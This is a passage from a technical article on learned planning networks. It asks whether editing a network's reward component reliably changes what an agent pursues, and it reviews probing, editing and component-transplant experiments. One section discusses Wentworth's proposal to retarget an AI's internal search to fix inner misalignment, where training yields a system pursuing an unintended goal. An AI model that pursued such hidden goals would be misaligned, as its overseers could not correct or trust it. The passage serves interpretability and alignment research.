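| Belgioioso, 151×35 | 60.0% | 90.6% | 95.4% | 95.8% |
| MIT, 41×83 | 86.2% | 96.0% | 91.4% | 94.4% |

Doubling the updates helped on every map, as expected if value has to propagate farther in a larger building. Increasing them to 450 helped further on two maps and hurt slightly on the others. Karkus and colleagues explain that a learned model can overfit to the number of updates used in training, so too many can make the plan worse. The adjusted frozen model from an earlier section is an extreme case, since it matched the true values only after exactly three updates.

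The 1.2-point drop in Freiburg may be chance, and even the MIT result is still higher than the one for 90 updates. Components that worked only with 90 updates would be unlikely to have performed this well with five times as many. The table is therefore better evidence that QMDP-net learned something reusable than that its components depended heavily on the number of updates.

### The case for a reward component that people can edit

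If an agent's objective were in a known place, people could inspect and replace it. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth (2022) proposes doing this with ordinary trained networks by finding the search process inside an AI and pointing it at the AI's own internal concept of a target people choose: "We just directly set the internal optimization target." He argues that this would eliminate the "inner alignment problem", the risk that training produces a system with a different goal from the intended one. People would still have to choose a good target, and Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence.

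His proposal assumes that the network contains a search that people can redirect, and that its internal concepts include a suitable target. A planner with a designated reward component seems to satisfy the first assumption by design, because its builders know where the rewards enter the search. But non-identifiability means that they may not know what those rewards represent. The edit to the frozen planner failed even though its search was fully redirectable.

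Commenters on Wentworth's post raised the related objection that efficient searches rely on shortcuts that suit one goal. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has heuristics for winning that would be of little use for maximizing its number of pawns. Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal, and that a system can generate new ones. In a maze, for instance, it can ignore the walls and use straight-line distance as a rough guide to any destination.

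In planners like TreeQN and MuZero, the learned value function is such a shortcut, and it depends on the goal. Suppose a planner for the two-state world has the true rewards and transitions but looks only one step ahead, then adds the learned value of the state it reaches, which is 0.8 for A and 2 for B. After the engineer sets the reward for staying in B to 0, moving from A to B is still worth −0.2 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.8, while staying in A is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The agent still goes to B because the value function reflects the old reward. A value iteration network avoids this by recalculating its values from the reward map each time.

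A learned value function can encode how the environment works as well as the agent's goal. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes an agent trained only to maximize reward in a game with health, tools and diamonds. Its developers made small changes to observed states and recorded how the predicted values changed. The value function encoded when the agent could collect a diamond and how food and water affected its health. Changing the game's rules would therefore make the value function wrong, even if the rewards stayed the same.

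Despite these problems, architecture and simplicity may keep many labels roughly right. Most of the exchanges in this reference require false transitions or rewards that differ from state to state, and a planner that uses the same small filter in every cell can't represent most of them. An encoder with a small receptive field can't put a finished route in the reward map. A reward map that marks the goal as high and obstacles as low is also a simple function of the input map, and both value iteration networks and QMDP-net learned something close to it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity can't identify a reward, but their argument applies to arbitrary planners, and here the designers fixed the maximum over actions.

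This reply is much weaker for large, flexible networks, and Shah and colleagues' experiment shows that joint training can go badly wrong even on small grids. The reply also fails for labels where the architecture forces an error, as with wall penalties.

Separating the target from training helps more. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) studies agents that receive a target from outside and search for actions whose predicted outcome is close to it. The researchers kept the model and search rule fixed and replaced the distant final goal with an intermediate target. When the search repeatedly sampled and refined action sequences, average success rose from 9.2% to 55.7% with targets chosen by a learned component, and to 59.8% with observed targets. Two rounds of refinement with an intermediate target worked better than 30 with the final goal. People can check these targets directly, but the experiment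 doesn't show whether they could safely edit a reward map that training produced.

### Testing whether the labels hold

If non-identifiability is the main problem, the same edit should have different effects in planners that perform equally well but started from different random weights. If instead architecture and simplicity keep the labels roughly right, most edits should have the predicted effect in every run, and the remaining errors should recur in the same places, such as walls. Agreement between runs wouldn't prove that the labels are right, though, because similar starting weights can lead every run to the same wrong answer.

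Editing a component is informative only if researchers record a prediction first. They could get one by running an exact planner with the edited reward map and the known real transitions, then compare its actions with the network's. Moving the goal in a value iteration network's reward map is a weak test, because the edit can work whether the map encodes only reward or also compensates for errors in the learned transitions. A better test is to raise a wall's entry to the level of open ground. If the entry encoded only a penalty, the agent should still take the detour, but if it compensated for a transition model that doesn't treat the wall as impassable, the agent will walk into the wall.

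*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) tests a model that infers agents' beliefs and desires from their movements by editing an inferred belief or desire and checking whether the predicted goal changes coherently. It also makes the same edit in a simulated agent and compares the agent's new goal with the model's prediction. The paper stresses that accurate predictions of behavior are not enough to show that the model's parts have separate causal roles.

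A failed edit is harder to interpret, because the information may still be present where the edit was made. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) replaced a language model's internal activity with activity from a version of the task in which the goal or the agent had moved. Replacing one layer did not change the chosen action in any of 456 runs, while replacing all layers always did. In a control where the best action should have stayed the same, the chosen action stayed the same in all 144 runs. The goal might be stored redundantly across layers, which would explain why replacing a single layer had no effect.

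Researchers could also exchange components between separately trained planners. If the labels are right, one planner's rewards should work with another's transitions once any differences in scale and sign are removed. In the two-state world, combining true rewards with frozen transitions leaves the agent in A, because the planner no longer predicts any benefit from moving. Combining frozen rewards with true transitions still produces the right actions, but the predicted value of moving from A is 1.4 instead of 0.8. Testing only the second combination's actions would miss the problem. For planners with learned internal states, researchers would have to align the coordinates first, or even components from two accurate models could fail when combined.

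*Searching for Goals* describes a related transplant in an agent for the survival game Craftax, which has no separate reward component. The researchers continued training copies of the agent on other rewards, such as one for killing cows, then moved the weights that changed most back into the original. Moving between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copies on their new tasks. But the copies started from the original's weights, so this is an easier test than combining weights from independent training runs. The researchers concluded that the moved weights strengthened reactions tied to particular goals and didn't form a general component that could accept any goal.

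The same study shows why tests for hidden goal information need a control. A common test is a linear probe, a simple model trained to predict something from a network's internal activity. Probes predicted the agent's likely goals accurately, but probes given only the raw observation did just as well, and using the probe directions to edit the agent didn't redirect it. A planner's input usually shows the goal, so finding the goal in the encoder is weak evidence of hidden goal information. A better test changes the goal in the observation while holding the reward map at its old values. If the actions change, goal information is reaching the planner by another route. CALVIN's actions should change, since its availability scores contain the goal's location.

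Information can also be readable without controlling behavior, so a direction in a model's internal activity that predicts value is not necessarily the one to edit. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on language models' internal activity to rank actions by value. The models navigated grids and shopped on a simulated website. On the grids, the probe found the best action while the model chose a worse one in 34% to 58% of cases, and the model chose the best action while the probe missed it in under 2%. Editing the models along the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects. An edit worked more reliably when it was learned from how internal activity changes as action values change. When the probe guided this edit, one model's average shopping reward rose from 0.358 to 0.452.

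Edits of learned planning have been more successful in agents that play Sokoban, which also lack designated planning components. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers wrote planned moves into the agent's internal activity, which made it form and carry out worse plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes edits to the weights of a Sokoban network whose plans faded after 10 to 15 squares. With the edits, its plans extended farther and it solved a 40×40 level that the original network had failed to solve. Both experiments changed how or what the agent planned without changing the reward it had learned to seek.

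Inspecting only the component called "reward" can miss an agent's objective. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) finds that, in agents that learn to reach specified goals, similarity between the internal representations of a place and the goal works as an implicit reward. When the researchers altered a patch of the environment to match the goal's representation, the agent often made a detour through it, even on runs where it still reached the real goal. In such an agent, changing the encoder that produces these representations also changes what the agent seeks.
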